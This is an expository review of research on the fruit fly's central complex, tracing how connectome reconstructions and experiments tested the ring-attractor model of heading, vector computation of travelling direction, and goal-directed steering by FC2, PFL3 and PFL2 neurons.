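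Such a route would complicate the shift model. Each Delta7 neuron has branches in every column of the bridge, but the bump occupies only a few columns at a time. If Delta7 neurons relay the bump to the shifting neurons, they must preserve its position, perhaps by processing signals separately in different branches.

Franconville and colleagues caution that the responses they saw may have passed through several synapses, and that a missing response may mean the connection was too weak for the calcium indicator to detect. A brain outside the body may also behave differently from one in a walking fly. Since they stimulated all the neurons of a type at once, they could not test connections between neurons of the same type. They also could not see whether each shifting neuron contacts compass neurons at an offset, which is the central requirement of the shift model.

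### Predictions for electron microscopy

Until then, modellers had mostly inferred the circuit's connections from overlapping branches in light microscopy images. Kakaria and de Bivort, for example, built a network of 60 model neurons this way from published catalogues of cell shapes. They assumed all cell types were excitatory except the bridge interneurons, which they treated as inhibitory because of their transmitter and their resemblance to inhibitory cells elsewhere.

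Their model reproduced the main behaviour of the bump, including its persistence and its jumps between competing landmarks, over a wide range of connection strengths. This makes the circuit design plausible, but it also means we can infer little about the exact wiring from a successful simulation. The model included direct connections from compass neurons to shifting neurons, for which Franconville and colleagues later found no evidence.

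Singer reports that researchers were already tracing the circuit with electron microscopy to compare its anatomy with the results of activity mapping. The main predictions were therefore in print before the reconstruction that would test them. Green and colleagues had warned that the full connectome would "surely reveal more complexity". Electron microscopy could show the location and number of synapses, but evidence for excitation or inhibition would have to come from other experiments.

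| Predicted connection | Basis for the prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compass neurons contact shifting neurons directly in the bridge | Overlapping branches and the shift model, although Franconville and colleagues saw no response | Few or no direct synapses, with Delta7 neurons providing the main route |
| Shifting neurons contact compass neurons in the ring, one step clockwise from the left side of the bridge and one step anticlockwise from the right | Cell shapes and the stimulation experiments of Green and colleagues | Synapses without a consistent offset, or with the same offset from both sides |
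| Compass neurons have excitatory routes to nearby compass neurons, directly or through other cells | The gradual drift of artificial bumps that Kim and colleagues observed | No such routes, or routes that reach distant wedges just as strongly |
| Inhibitory neurons connect each part of the ring with all distant parts about equally | The similar thresholds for jumps of 90 and 180 degrees | Inhibitory connections concentrated on the opposite side of the ring |
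| Ring neurons contact compass neurons | Overlapping branches and the inhibition that Franconville and colleagues recorded | Few or no direct synapses |
| Shifting neurons from the two sides of the bridge receive separate inputs that could carry turning signals | Their opposite responses to turns | Only shared inputs, with no difference between the sides |
| Other neurons contact the endings of shifting neurons in the ring | The sharp peaks that Green and colleagues recorded there | Endings with outputs but no inputs |

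## Targeted reconstruction of the fly's heading circuit

The laboratory that made several of these predictions also tested them. In *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor* (2020), Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues traced part of the heading circuit in electron micrographs, identified the transmitters its cells use, and silenced some of the cell types in walking flies.

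### Forty-four neurons from one brain

The team used existing images of thin sections through the whole brain of one adult fly, released in 2018, and traced only cell types that earlier work had linked to the ring attractor. Four of these types are columnar, meaning each neuron connects a small part of the ring to one glomerulus of the bridge. They are the compass neurons, the two subtypes of shifting neuron (P-EN1 and P-EN2), and the P-EG neurons. Delta7 neurons and ring neurons each spread more widely within a single structure.

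| Cell type | Neurons traced | Assumed total in the brain | Transmitter |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Compass neurons | 10 | 54 | Acetylcholine |
| P-EN1 | 8 | 16 | Acetylcholine |
| P-EN2 | 8 | 16 | Acetylcholine |
| P-EG | 4 | 16 | Acetylcholine |
| Delta7 | 7 | 40 | Glutamate |
| Ring neurons | 7, all of type R4d | 100, all types | GABA |

The columnar neurons all came from glomeruli 5 to 7 on each side of the bridge. Because each cell type repeats in a regular pattern, the team expected the connections there to recur in the rest of the circuit. That was reasonable, but Hulse and colleagues later found an exception in the outermost glomeruli, where a different cell type, EPGt, replaces the usual compass neurons.

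At least two people worked on each neuron, one tracing it and another checking the result. They left out branches and synapses that were still ambiguous after an expert checked them. They counted a site as a synapse only if it had an active zone with vesicles and at least two of three other features: a dense structure on the sending side, a visible cleft, and a thickened membrane on the receiving side. If the thickening was not visible, they counted every cell with open access to the cleft as a recipient.

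The team also marked synapses whose partners it had not traced. After scaling up its counts to include the untraced neurons of each type, it estimated that the chosen cell types accounted for about 60 percent of the inputs in the ring and bridge, and about 40 percent of the inputs in the noduli and of the outputs in all regions. The remaining synapses belonged to neurons outside the reconstruction.

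### Transmitters and receptors

To find out which connections excite and which inhibit, the team labelled each cell type with a fluorescent protein, separated the cells from dissected brains and sequenced their RNA. The sequences showed which genes for making and packaging transmitters were active. The team checked the results for some types by staining the RNA in intact brains.

All four columnar types use acetylcholine, which usually excites neurons in the fly brain, while the ring neurons use GABA, which usually inhibits them. Delta7 neurons use glutamate, which can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, depending on the receptor. The compass neurons contained RNA for a glutamate receptor that inhibits the cell by letting in chloride. This fits the inhibition that Franconville and colleagues had recorded, but the amount of this RNA did not differ significantly from the amount in the whole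 brain.

RNA also does not show where on a neuron a receptor sits, which was a particular problem for the shifting neurons. Recordings suggested that Delta7 neurons inhibit P-EN1 and excite P-EN2, but the team found no clear difference in glutamate channel RNA between the two subtypes.

### Local excitation

The compass neurons excite one another directly. Compass neurons in the same wedge of the ring were densely connected, and some also made a few synapses onto those in neighbouring wedges. Anatomists had classified the compass neurons' branches in the ring as inputs, so most wiring diagrams omitted these synapses.

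Kakaria and de Bivort had proposed that P-EG neurons help the bump persist by feeding excitation directly back to the compass neurons. The reconstruction showed strong connections from compass neurons to P-EG neurons in the bridge, but no synapses from P-EG neurons back onto compass neurons in the ring. Instead, the P-EG neurons contacted P-EN2 neurons, which contacted the compass neurons. The excitation therefore returns after three synapses instead of two, which may make this loop slower.

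To find out whether compass neurons generate the bump or copy it from elsewhere, the team blocked their output with a heat-activated protein, as Green and colleagues had done with the shifting neurons. They recorded each fly at room temperature, then warmed the fluid around its brain to 30 °C and recorded again. In the ten flies tested, the normal bump disappeared. When the fly turned, the whole ring lit up and soon dimmed, although in some flies one region was brighter than the rest. The bump still followed the fly's heading in warmed control flies without the blocking protein in these cells, so warming alone did not explain the effect.

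This is good evidence that the compass neurons' output helps create the bump, but it does not show which of their synapses matter, because the treatment blocked their connections with one another as well as those onto the shifting, P-EG and Delta7 neurons.

To test the loop through P-EN2, the team expressed a potassium channel in the P-EN2 neurons of five flies, which made those neurons less excitable. In the dark, the bump almost disappeared. When a stripe was visible, the bump returned and followed the fly's movements. P-EN2 therefore seems to help sustain the bump when the fly has no landmark.

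The comparison was less well controlled than the one with compass neurons, because the treated and control groups were different flies. To switch on the potassium channel, the team had kept the treated flies at 30 °C for two days before the experiment, while the controls stayed at 21.5 °C. The two groups therefore differed in more than P-EN2 activity, and the treated flies' circuits had time to adjust. The treatment may also have affected some P-EN1 neurons, because one of the two genetic lines the team used came from the study by Green and colleagues, whose lines contained a mixture of both subtypes.

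### Long-range inhibition

The Delta7 neurons had the connections needed to suppress activity away from the bump. Each one receives input from compass neurons across much of the bridge, but little from the ones it inhibits, which are in only two or three glomeruli. The inhibition a compass neuron receives is therefore driven mainly by compass neurons that represent other headings.

Recordings were consistent with this arrangement. The team imaged compass neurons and Delta7 neurons simultaneously in ten flies, using a green indicator for one type and a red one for the other, with the colours swapped in half the flies. Delta7 activity peaked on the opposite side of the ring from the compass bump.

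Inhibition that peaks opposite the bump doesn't obviously fit the laser experiments of Kim and colleagues, which favoured uniform inhibition. The circuit may combine several patterns, since ring neurons also inhibit compass neurons and appear to do so more evenly. Turner-Evans and colleagues suggested that their combined effect could explain some of the suppression Kim and colleagues saw. Franconville and colleagues had found that a ring neuron type with branches in the gall also inhibits compass neurons. Turner-Evans and colleagues confirmed that this type uses GABA but did not reconstruct it.

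Blocking the output of Delta7 neurons left a single bump in the compass. The bump was about as wide as in controls, but it was dimmer and moved erratically. If Delta7 neurons were the main source of inhibition, blocking their output should have increased compass activity and might have produced several bumps.

The team measured the erratic movement as the ratio between how far the bump and the fly turned within 4-second windows. A ratio of 1 means that the bump followed the turn exactly. When the team blocked Delta7 output, the ratios became significantly more variable both in the dark (p = 0.0005) and with a stripe in view (p = 0.0097). Control flies showed no such change when warmed.

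Delta7 neurons therefore help the bump follow the fly's heading, but the bump can still form when their output is reduced. The experiment does not show whether a bump would form without any Delta7 output, because the treatment may have left some transmission intact. The analysis also included only periods with a clear bump, so it could have missed times when the bump broke down.

### The shift during a turn

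The reconstruction supported the main prediction about turning. Compass neurons contacted P-EN1 neurons in the same glomerulus of the bridge, and P-EN1 neurons connected most strongly to compass neurons in the ring at the offset the shift model requires.

Compass neurons therefore do synapse directly onto P-EN1 neurons, although Franconville and colleagues had seen no response to these connections, and the anatomy does not explain why. Delta7 neurons also contacted P-EN1 neurons, which confirms that the indirect route exists too.

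In the bridge, P-EN2 neurons received only weak direct input from compass neurons but strong indirect input through Delta7 neurons. The shift model had treated all shifting neurons alike, so the wiring supported it for the other subtype but not in the same way for P-EN2.

The number of P-EN1 neurons per glomerulus also varied between one and two, which could have made the bump move more easily through some parts of the ring than others. But the total number of P-EN1 synapses onto each compass neuron was about the same whether they came from one cell or two (p = 0.30). With only 20 measurements, the test could have missed a moderate difference, but doubling the number of cells clearly did not double the number of synapses.

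The team did not trace the neurons that bring turning signals to the noduli, so it could not test the prediction that the shifting neurons from the two sides of the bridge receive separate inputs. It also did not silence P-EN1 neurons. When it blocked the compass neurons' output, the whole ring responded to turns, probably because P-EN1 neurons still received turning signals but no longer received the position of the bump. This interpretation fits the model, but most of the direct evidence that shifting neurons move the bump still comes from the 2017 experiments.

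### Visual landmarks

Only some ring neurons respond to visual scenes, so the team first had to decide which ones to trace. It put a calcium indicator into single ring neurons of different types and rotated a bright stripe around the fly. R4d neurons responded strongly and consistently to a stripe on their own side of the head. The team then traced seven R4d neurons in the existing image stack.

These ring neurons made many more synapses onto compass neurons than onto P-EN1 neurons, which supports the prediction that visual signals reach the compass neurons directly. The team's colour scale for these counts goes up to about 20 synapses between a single ring neuron and a single compass neuron.

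Models also predicted how this input could hold the bump in place. A stripe in a given direction activates certain ring neurons, which inhibit most of the compass neurons but spare those in one part of the ring, and the bump settles there. If experience adjusts the strength of the connections, the spared part can differ from fly to fly, which would explain why the offset between stripe and bump varies.

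The synapse counts did not show such a gap in the inhibition. Each ring neuron made a fairly constant number of synapses in every sector the team had reconstructed. The gap could lie elsewhere in the ring, or the synapses could differ in strength rather than number. The second possibility is a bigger problem for connectomics, because synapse counts might then not reveal the feature that ties the compass to a scene.

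The team's recordings provided indirect evidence for the gap. A stripe normally increased the compass neurons' average activity, but reduced it when the team blocked those neurons' output. The researchers took this to mean that visual input increases inhibition across most of the ring while reducing it near the bump. But the drop alone shows only that overall inhibition increased, and the normal rise could come partly from compass neurons exciting one another in the intact circuit.

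Blocking the cells that carry visual signals to the ring neurons had a more specific effect. The compass bump remained, but with a stripe in view, its tracking errors were about as large as in darkness. This confirms that the pathway supplies the visual reference. It does not show that R4d neurons are essential, because the blocked cells also supply other types of ring neuron.

Walking flies normally keep the stripe at different angles, and each fly returns to its own angle across trials. When the same treatment blocked the visual pathway, the compass neurons or the Delta7 neurons, the flies could still see the stripe, but they all walked towards it instead of keeping it at their own angles.

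### Synapses that no model had included

The reconstruction showed that many neuronal branches both receive and send signals within a single structure, whereas modellers had generally treated a neuron's branches in one structure as either inputs or outputs. In the ring, for example, P-EN1 neurons excite compass neurons, as predicted, but compass neurons also synapse back onto P-EN1 neurons. The two cell types therefore form loops within the ring in addition to the larger loop through the bridge.

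Turner-Evans and colleagues had found a hint of this in 2017. They used a marker for sites of transmitter release and expected to see it mainly in the compass neurons' branches in the bridge, but in 10 of 15 brains its levels were similar in the ring and the bridge. The marker could not show which cells received the output.

Turner-Evans and colleagues (2020) proposed that the local loops help the compass neurons stay active while the fly stands still, and that they might also let the bump move more smoothly than so few neurons would otherwise allow. Compass neurons contain RNA for an acetylcholine receptor whose mammalian counterpart can reduce a neuron's own transmitter release, so they may be able to keep this excitation from running out of control. The team did not test any of these functions by removing the local synapses.

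The ring neurons also connected heavily with one another. The scale for these connections runs to about 70 synapses per pair, more than three times the scale for their connections with compass neurons. Earlier anatomical work in locusts and flies had pointed to such connections, but most models of the heading circuit left them out. The team suggested that ring neurons might compete, so that one visual feature dominates a complex scene, or might adjust total inhibition so that a scene with many features does not suppress the compass neurons too much. In support of mutual inhibition, the overall activity of R4d neurons fell when a stripe was visible, even though the stripe excited individual cells.

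Delta7 neurons also made strong connections with each other. The team could not tell whether these connections excite or inhibit, because the RNA results for the neurons' receptors were inconclusive. Shifting neurons on the same side of the bridge connected with one another in the noduli, and the team could not explain why.

The wiring may also explain why P-EN2 activity in the ring had differed from what Green and colleagues expected from the bridge. P-EN2 neurons receive strong input from Delta7 neurons in the bridge and from P-EG neurons in the ring. The team built a computer model from the neurons' traced shapes and injected current at the Delta7 synapses. The signal spread through the branches in the bridge but had only a small effect in the ring. A single neuron may therefore carry largely separate signals in each, but the model did not include the voltage-gated channels that could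 carry a strong signal between them.

### Containing the components and depending on them

Turner-Evans and colleagues concluded that the network "contains the core components of a ring attractor". The reconstruction supports this claim because it includes local excitation, long-range inhibition, an offset loop for turns and visual input to the compass neurons. They also compared the measured wiring with the connections in their 2017 model, which they had tuned without knowing the synapse counts, and found them similar. The comparison was not fully independent, because they extended the counts from the traced neurons to the whole ring and changed the old model to represent Delta7 neurons separately. The original version had included the effect of these neurons only indirectly.

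The claim does not imply that the fly's heading signal depends on each component. The connections and activity of the Delta7 neurons fit the long-range inhibition that theorists had described, but a single bump survived when the team blocked the neurons' output. Other inhibitory neurons may have been enough to maintain it. The bump almost disappeared in the dark when the team silenced P-EN2, even though the loop through P-EG and P-EN2 was not part of the standard theory.

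Testing a single connection would require removing it while leaving the neurons' other synapses intact, but all the silencing experiments acted on whole cell types. Blocking compass neurons, for instance, breaks every loop they belong to, so it cannot show whether their synapses onto one another are necessary. Redundancy is another problem, because if two loops can each sustain the bump, silencing either one may have little effect even though both contribute in a normal fly.

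The reconstruction also cannot rule out contributions from the cells it omitted. The team chose neurons that seemed likely to belong to a ring attractor, and about 40 percent of the inputs in the ring and bridge came from cell types the team had not traced. Those inputs could include other sources of inhibition or excitation that shape the bump.

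## The complete map of the fly's central complex and the experiments it led to

A year after Turner-Evans and colleagues published their partial reconstruction, Hulse and colleagues published a map of the whole central complex. They identified many of the inputs the earlier tracing had left out and showed where the heading signal goes next. Much of that signal goes to the fan-shaped body, a structure of layers and columns where physiologists have since recorded signals for the direction a fly is travelling and the direction it is trying to keep.

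### About 3,000 neurons from one fly

The hemibrain images cover part of the central brain of a single five-day-old female fly. They contain the whole ellipsoid body, bridge and fan-shaped body and both noduli, but they cut off several neighbouring regions on the left, including most of the left lateral accessory lobe, where the central complex sends its steering signals.

Hulse and colleagues sorted the roughly 3,000 neurons of the central complex into hundreds of types. Most of the newly described neurons were in the fan-shaped body, which has 598 interneurons linking its layers and columns. The map also replaced assumptions about the size of the heading circuit with counts:

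| Cell type | Total assumed by Turner-Evans and colleagues | Count in the hemibrain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compass neurons | 54 | 46, plus 4 of the EPGt type |
| P-EN1 | 16 | 20 |
| P-EN2 | 16 | 22 |
| P-EG | 16 | 18 |
| Delta7 | 40 | 42 |
| Ring neurons | 100 | 257 |

The small differences could reflect variation between flies, but the difference in ring neurons is too large for that to be likely. Ring neurons fall into 23 types, and Turner-Evans and colleagues had traced only one of them.

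Proofreaders had not corrected every region equally, so Hulse and colleagues checked whether this affected their results. They measured completeness as the share of synapses on fragments joined to an identified neuron. In the ellipsoid body, they compared the same neurons before and after intensive proofreading. The neurons gained many synapses with known partners, but the fraction of input from each partner hardly changed.

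In the bridge, the team compared two intensively proofread glomeruli with their less complete counterparts on the other side, and the proportions again agreed closely. Columns of the fan-shaped body matched less closely, which Hulse and colleagues attribute partly to unclear boundaries between columns and partly to real differences. The map's relative connection strengths are therefore more reliable than its raw synapse counts, especially when comparing regions.

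These checks do not address variation between animals. The hemibrain fly lacked one type of columnar neuron, the "canal" cell, that light microscopists had found in other flies. Some types have only one cell on each side of the brain, so the map contains at most two examples of each.

### Visual input through inhibitory neurons

The hemibrain confirmed that P-EN1 and P-EN2 neurons, which look identical under a light microscope, have different connections. Hulse and colleagues also used it to follow visual signals through several stages to the compass.

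Visual signals travel from the photoreceptors through the medulla, part of the optic lobe, to the anterior optic tubercle. About 40 medulla neurons converge on each neuron that carries the signal onward from the tubercle, which probably enlarges the area of the visual field that neuron responds to. The neurons leaving the tubercle contact ring neurons in the bulb, and the ring neurons send branches around the entire ellipsoid body. Most ring neurons use GABA, so visual signals reach the compass mainly as inhibition.

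Some ring neurons respond to the orientation of polarised light in the sky, and others to wind. Physiologists had found that one type, ER3a_b, responds to wind direction but does not directly affect the compass. The hemibrain map helped explain this by showing that these cells lack direct synapses onto compass neurons.

Most other types of ring neuron contact compass neurons all around the ring, so the gap in inhibition that would let a landmark hold the bump in place must come from differences between these synapses.

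### How experience changes the visual input

Two 2019 studies, by Fisher and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, indicated that the synapses differ in strength and change with experience. Fisher's team recorded electrically from compass neurons and found that a visual cue inhibited each neuron only when the cue was in certain positions. This pattern of inhibition changed over minutes as the fly explored an altered virtual environment. Kim's team combined imaging with light stimulation in tethered flying flies and concluded that the change depends on which ring neurons and compass neurons are active at the same time.

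Suppose a stripe activates a ring neuron while the bump is in wedge 3. If that neuron's synapses onto the active compass neurons weaken, it will later inhibit every wedge except wedge 3. Whenever the fly faces the same way again, the stripe will activate the ring neuron and the bump will return to wedge 3. In a fly whose bump was in wedge 7 when it first saw the stripe, the synapses onto wedge 7 would weaken instead.

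Hulse and colleagues looked for traces of this learning in the synapse counts. Compass neurons in the same wedge represent the same heading, so learning should have given them similar input patterns. The team tested whether the counts from each type of ring neuron were more alike within wedges than between them, and compared the result with 1,000 random shuffles of the connections.

Six of the eight types tested, including ER4d, showed no significant pattern. The ER4d result agrees with the counts by Turner-Evans and colleagues. A seventh type, ER1_a, showed a weak pattern (p = 0.028), but with eight types tested, one such result is fairly likely by chance.

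Only ER4m, which responds to polarised light, had a clear pattern (p < 0.001). Cells from each hemisphere connected more strongly to the opposite half of the ring. Polarised light looks the same when a fly turns by 180 degrees, so a compass that relied on it alone would confuse opposite headings. Hulse and colleagues suggest that the pattern of connections helps resolve this ambiguity. A pattern this regular could well be innate rather than learned.

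The negative results do not contradict the 2019 experiments, because synapses can change strength within minutes without changing in number, and nobody knows what the hemibrain fly had seen. The map showed which ring neurons could take part in the learning, but physiologists still have to measure what a particular fly has learned.

### How a row of neurons can represent a vector

Hulse and colleagues proposed that Delta7 neurons give the heading signal a particular shape before other neurons carry it out of the bridge. Across the columns, activity rises and falls like a sine wave. A pattern of this kind can represent a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction:

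a(θ) = b + L cos(θ − φ)

Here a is the activity of the column assigned to direction θ, and b is a baseline that keeps the activity from being negative. The height of the wave, L, is the length of the vector, and the position of the wave's peak, φ, is the vector's direction.

Two useful operations become simple in this form. Moving the whole pattern sideways rotates the vector, and adding two patterns column by column adds their vectors. Take one population of neurons that represents a vector of length 3 pointing to 0 degrees and another that represents a vector of length 4 pointing to 90 degrees. With only four columns and the baseline left out, the activities are:

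| Column direction | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vector of length 3 at 0° | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Vector of length 4 at 90° | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | −3 | −4 |

The sum is a sine wave with a height of 5 and a peak at about 53 degrees. Drawing the two arrows end to end gives the same answer, since they form the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. Rotating the vector of length 3 by 90 degrees only requires each neuron to send its output one column over, which changes 3, 0, −3, 0 into 0, 3, 0, −3.

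The wiring of the fan-shaped body has the necessary shifts. Neurons from the bridge bring in the heading signal and terminate at offsets that depend on their type, much as the shifting neurons do in the ellipsoid body. Some interneurons then carry signals from one column to another several columns away. A connection that spans half the width of the structure reverses the vector.

However, the anatomy cannot show that the activity is sinusoidal or that the receiving neurons add their inputs as the scheme requires. Recordings had already given the scheme some support. Currier, Matheson and Nagel (2020), in *Encoding and control of orientation to airflow*, recorded from a group of P-FN neurons, which run from the bridge and noduli to the fan-shaped body. Cells in each hemisphere responded best to airflow from 45 degrees to their own side. The two preferred directions are at right angles, so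 they can serve as the axes of a coordinate system. Flies with these cells silenced no longer chose appropriate corrective turns after the airflow changed.

### From heading to travelling direction

A fly does not always travel in the direction it faces. Wind can push it sideways in flight, and a fly can walk sideways or backwards. To keep track of where it has gone, it has to combine its heading with its motion relative to its body.

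Four populations of P-FN neurons, the PFNd and PFNv cells on each side of the brain, provide the signals for this calculation. Each population represents a vector whose direction follows the compass and whose length depends on how fast the fly is moving along one axis fixed relative to its body.

Suppose the four axes point 45 degrees and 135 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead, and a fly facing north slides east, directly to its right, at a speed of 10. The forward-right population, whose axis points north-east, represents a vector of length 7.1 in that direction. The backward-right population represents a vector of the same length pointing south-east. The two populations on the left stay silent because the fly is moving away from their preferred directions. The north and south parts of the two active vectors cancel, so the vectors add up to one of length 10 pointing east.

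If the fly turns to face east and again slides to its right, the same two populations are active and their vectors have the same lengths. But the compass has rotated both vectors by 90 degrees, so they now point south-east and south-west. Their sum points south, the fly's new direction of travel.

Two perpendicular axes would be enough if each population could also represent negative lengths. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* explains that these neurons signal to downstream cells only when they are depolarised, so each population covers just one direction along its axis. The study also found that calcium spikes can reverse the vector a population represents. That reversal depends on electrical properties of the cell membrane, which a map of synapses does not record.

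### Testing the travelling-direction signal

Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022), in *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, looked for the result of this addition in living flies. They started from an observation, not from a connection in the map. The activity bump in PFR neurons, which link the bridge and fan-shaped body, sometimes drifted away from the compass bump, especially when a walking fly paused, which should not happen if the PFR bump were just a second copy of the heading signal.

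The team tested whether the PFR bump represented the direction of travel instead. They tethered flies in flight, so the flies had to judge their motion mainly from the moving scene around them. They then displayed patterns that simulated forward, backward or sideways travel while imaging the compass and PFR neurons together. This separated travelling direction from heading, which ordinary forward flight does not do. PFR neurons and hΔB interneurons tracked the travelling direction.

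Rockefeller University's *How a fly's brain calculates its position in space* likens the calculation to breaking a trajectory into components, as students do in physics class. The theorist Abbott helped Lyu and Maimon work out how four classes of neurons sensitive to visual motion could supply those components.

Lu and colleagues, in *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space* (2021), studied the inputs to this calculation in walking flies and found that PFNd and PFNv neurons respond to both heading and body velocity. Velocity signals from brain regions involved in locomotion multiply the heading signal. The vector scheme requires multiplication because it changes a sine wave's height without moving its peak. Adding a velocity signal to every column would raise the baseline and leave the vector's length unchanged.

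Lu and colleagues worked with motor and sensory signals in walking flies, while Lyu and colleagues used vision alone to control the apparent direction of travel in flying flies. Together, the two experiments make it less likely that the signal is specific to one form of movement.

Both teams had released early versions of their studies by 2020, and Hulse and colleagues cited them when they proposed that the fan-shaped body performs vector calculations. So neither study tested predictions that Hulse and colleagues had already published. The hemibrain data also came out in 2020, so all three groups could use the same wiring. The agreement between the anatomy and the recordings is good evidence for the mechanism, but the recordings partly shaped the interpretation of the anatomy.

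### A signal for the fly's goal

To steer by its heading, the fly must compare it with the direction it is trying to keep. In 2022, *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation* still described experimental evidence for goal signals in the fan-shaped body as sparse.

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, looked for a goal signal in FC2 neurons, which receive and send signals within the fan-shaped body. Older theories had suggested that columnar neurons there might represent a goal. The connectome made FC2 neurons good candidates because they synapse directly onto PFL3 neurons, which also receive the heading signal and contact neurons involved in steering.

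The flies walked on a ball with a single bar in view, as in the earlier compass experiments. In this setup, a hungry, warm fly often walks straight for hundreds of body lengths at an arbitrary angle to the bar, so its heading and goal are nearly the same. To separate them, the team suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds. This changed the fly's apparent heading. If the fly later turned back to its old course, its goal had presumably stayed the same.

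The compass bump moved by about 90 degrees on average in 14 trials from five flies, while the FC2 bump stayed in place in 17 trials from seven flies. The team analysed only trials in which the fly clearly returned to its previous heading, because they needed that return to infer its goal. The result therefore does not show what FC2 neurons do when a fly abandons its course.

The team then used a laser to create an FC2 bump at one of two positions, about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. If the bump's position sets the goal, moving the bump from one position to the other should make the fly turn around. In 16 flies, the average headings for the two positions differed by 166 degrees, close to the 173 degrees expected from the laser's positions. Ten control flies without the light-sensitive channel did not switch direction in this way.

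This is strong evidence that FC2 activity can set the direction a fly walks. FC2 neurons may not store the goal themselves, because their bump sometimes drifted while the fly kept to the same course over a longer period. The goal could instead be stored in the synapses onto them or in a molecular change that calcium imaging does not detect.

### Comparing heading with goal

The fly has 24 PFL3 neurons. Each receives a heading signal in the bridge and a goal signal in the fan-shaped body, and sends its output to the left or right lateral accessory lobe. More activity on one side should make the fly turn toward that side.

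Mussells Pires and colleagues recorded electrically from PFL3 neurons while flies held a course. A cell's firing depended on heading, but also on the goal. Neurons that project to the left lobe responded most strongly to changes in heading when the goal lay 50 to 70 degrees to the left of the cell's preferred heading. The team described the firing rate with a simple equation:

r = f( cos(H − Hₚ) + d cos(G − Gₚ) )

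H is the fly's heading and G is its goal. Hₚ and Gₚ are the cell's preferred heading and goal, and d sets the strength of the goal signal relative to the heading signal. The function f turns the sum of the two signals into a firing rate. Because f is curved, the same change in heading has a larger effect when the goal signal has already brought the cell closer to firing. The equation fitted the average firing rates closely (R² = 0.95).

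In their model, Mussells Pires and colleagues took the preferred angles of all 24 cells from the connectome and estimated d and f from the electrical recordings. They assumed that each of 12 columns has a pair of neurons with the same preferred goal but different preferred headings, one projecting left and the other right. The summed outputs balanced when the simulated fly faced its goal, with an error of 0.06 degrees (standard deviation) across all goals. This precision comes from the model's symmetry, and real neurons are unlikely to match it.

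In *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) studied the same circuit and described the comparison in terms of vectors. The left- and right-projecting PFL3 neurons receive copies of the heading vector rotated by 67.5 degrees in opposite directions. A related cell type, PFL2, receives a copy rotated by 180 degrees. Each group adds the goal vector to its copy, and the sum is longest when the two vectors point the same way.

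If the heading and goal vectors each have a length of 1, the sums have the following lengths:

| Fly's heading relative to its goal | PFL3, left-projecting | PFL3, right-projecting | PFL2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aligned | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 30° to the right | 1.89 | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| 90° to the right | 1.96 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| Opposite | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.00 |

When a fly faces to the right of its goal, the left-projecting group is more active and the fly turns left. This requires the neurons to have a curved response. If they responded linearly, the peaks and troughs of the wave would cancel when a downstream cell added up all the columns, and the total would not depend on the length of the vector. In the earlier example, 3, 4, −3 and −4 add up to zero. If the negative values are replaced with zero, the total is 7, and doubling the vector doubles the total.

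### Activating and silencing the steering neurons

Mussells Pires and colleagues imaged PFL3 outputs in ten flies and found that when activity rose on one side, the flies turned more to that side about 100 milliseconds later. Stimulating PFL3 neurons in one lobe also made flies turn towards it in 92 percent of trials. Stimulating PFL1 neurons, which look similar but have different connections, did not make flies turn.

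Silencing the PFL3 neurons was a harder test because the available fly lines targeted only about 10 of the 24. A fly could still hold some courses with the remaining cells, so the team trained each fly to hold six courses. A stream of air came from a fixed direction in the virtual world for 30 seconds, and the fly turned into it. After the air stopped, the researchers moved the bar by 180 degrees and checked whether the fly returned to the direction the air had come from.

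Flies with silenced compass neurons still turned into the wind but could not return to that direction afterwards. Remembering the goal, or acting on it, therefore seems to require the compass. Flies with partly silenced PFL3 neurons held between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer correct directions than controls. The loss was small, but about what simulations with 7 to 17 missing cells predicted. The difference was barely significant in one of the two main experiments (p = 0.04) and very clear in the other. Other genetic methods gave weaker effects in the same direction.

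Westeinde and colleagues also found that the difference between left and right activity followed the fly's error and predicted its turning. This comparison used 23 flies from a line that labelled both PFL2 and PFL3 neurons. The team attributed the signals to PFL3 because they were strongest near the goal, whereas PFL2 signals peaked opposite the goal. The separate recordings by Mussells Pires and colleagues support this interpretation.

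### A role that the wiring did not reveal

The table above shows a weakness of steering with PFL3 alone. When the fly faces directly away from its goal, the left and right signals balance, just as they do when it faces the goal. Engineers call this "false nulling", because a device can get stuck pointing the wrong way.

Real flies turn quickly when facing away from the goal, as Westeinde and colleagues found by measuring the behaviour of 46 flies. The team suspected that PFL2 neurons caused this fast turning, since their activity should be highest when the fly faces that way. Each PFL2 neuron contacts steering cells on both sides of the brain, so it cannot favour a left or right turn. Researchers had earlier proposed that these neurons make the fly walk forward faster.

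To test this, the researchers put a channel that opens in response to ATP into the PFL2 neurons of 12 flies and applied ATP to the neurons' branches in the bridge. Eleven control flies lacked the channel. The treated flies turned more, in unpredictable directions, and those that had been walking forward reversed. Imaging in 33 flies showed that PFL2 activity was lowest when the fly faced its goal and highest when it faced the opposite way. PFL2 neurons therefore seem to strengthen turning when the error is large, and PFL3 neurons determine the direction of the turn.

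This study started from the connectome, which made it possible to identify the three groups of neurons and predict how far their heading signals would be shifted. But the wiring was compatible with opposite effects on walking speed, and only stimulation and recordings could show which was correct. Westeinde and colleagues trace the idea of steering by comparing a heading with a goal to work by Mittelstaedt about sixty years earlier.

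Other predictions from the map held up better. About 80 percent of the heading input to PFL2 and PFL3 neurons comes from Delta7 neurons, which release glutamate. If glutamate inhibits these cells, the heading signal should reach them mostly as inhibition. Westeinde and colleagues recorded from 12 PFL3 and 10 PFL2 neurons and saw frequent inhibitory signals, whose rate rose as the fly's heading moved away from the cell's preferred heading.

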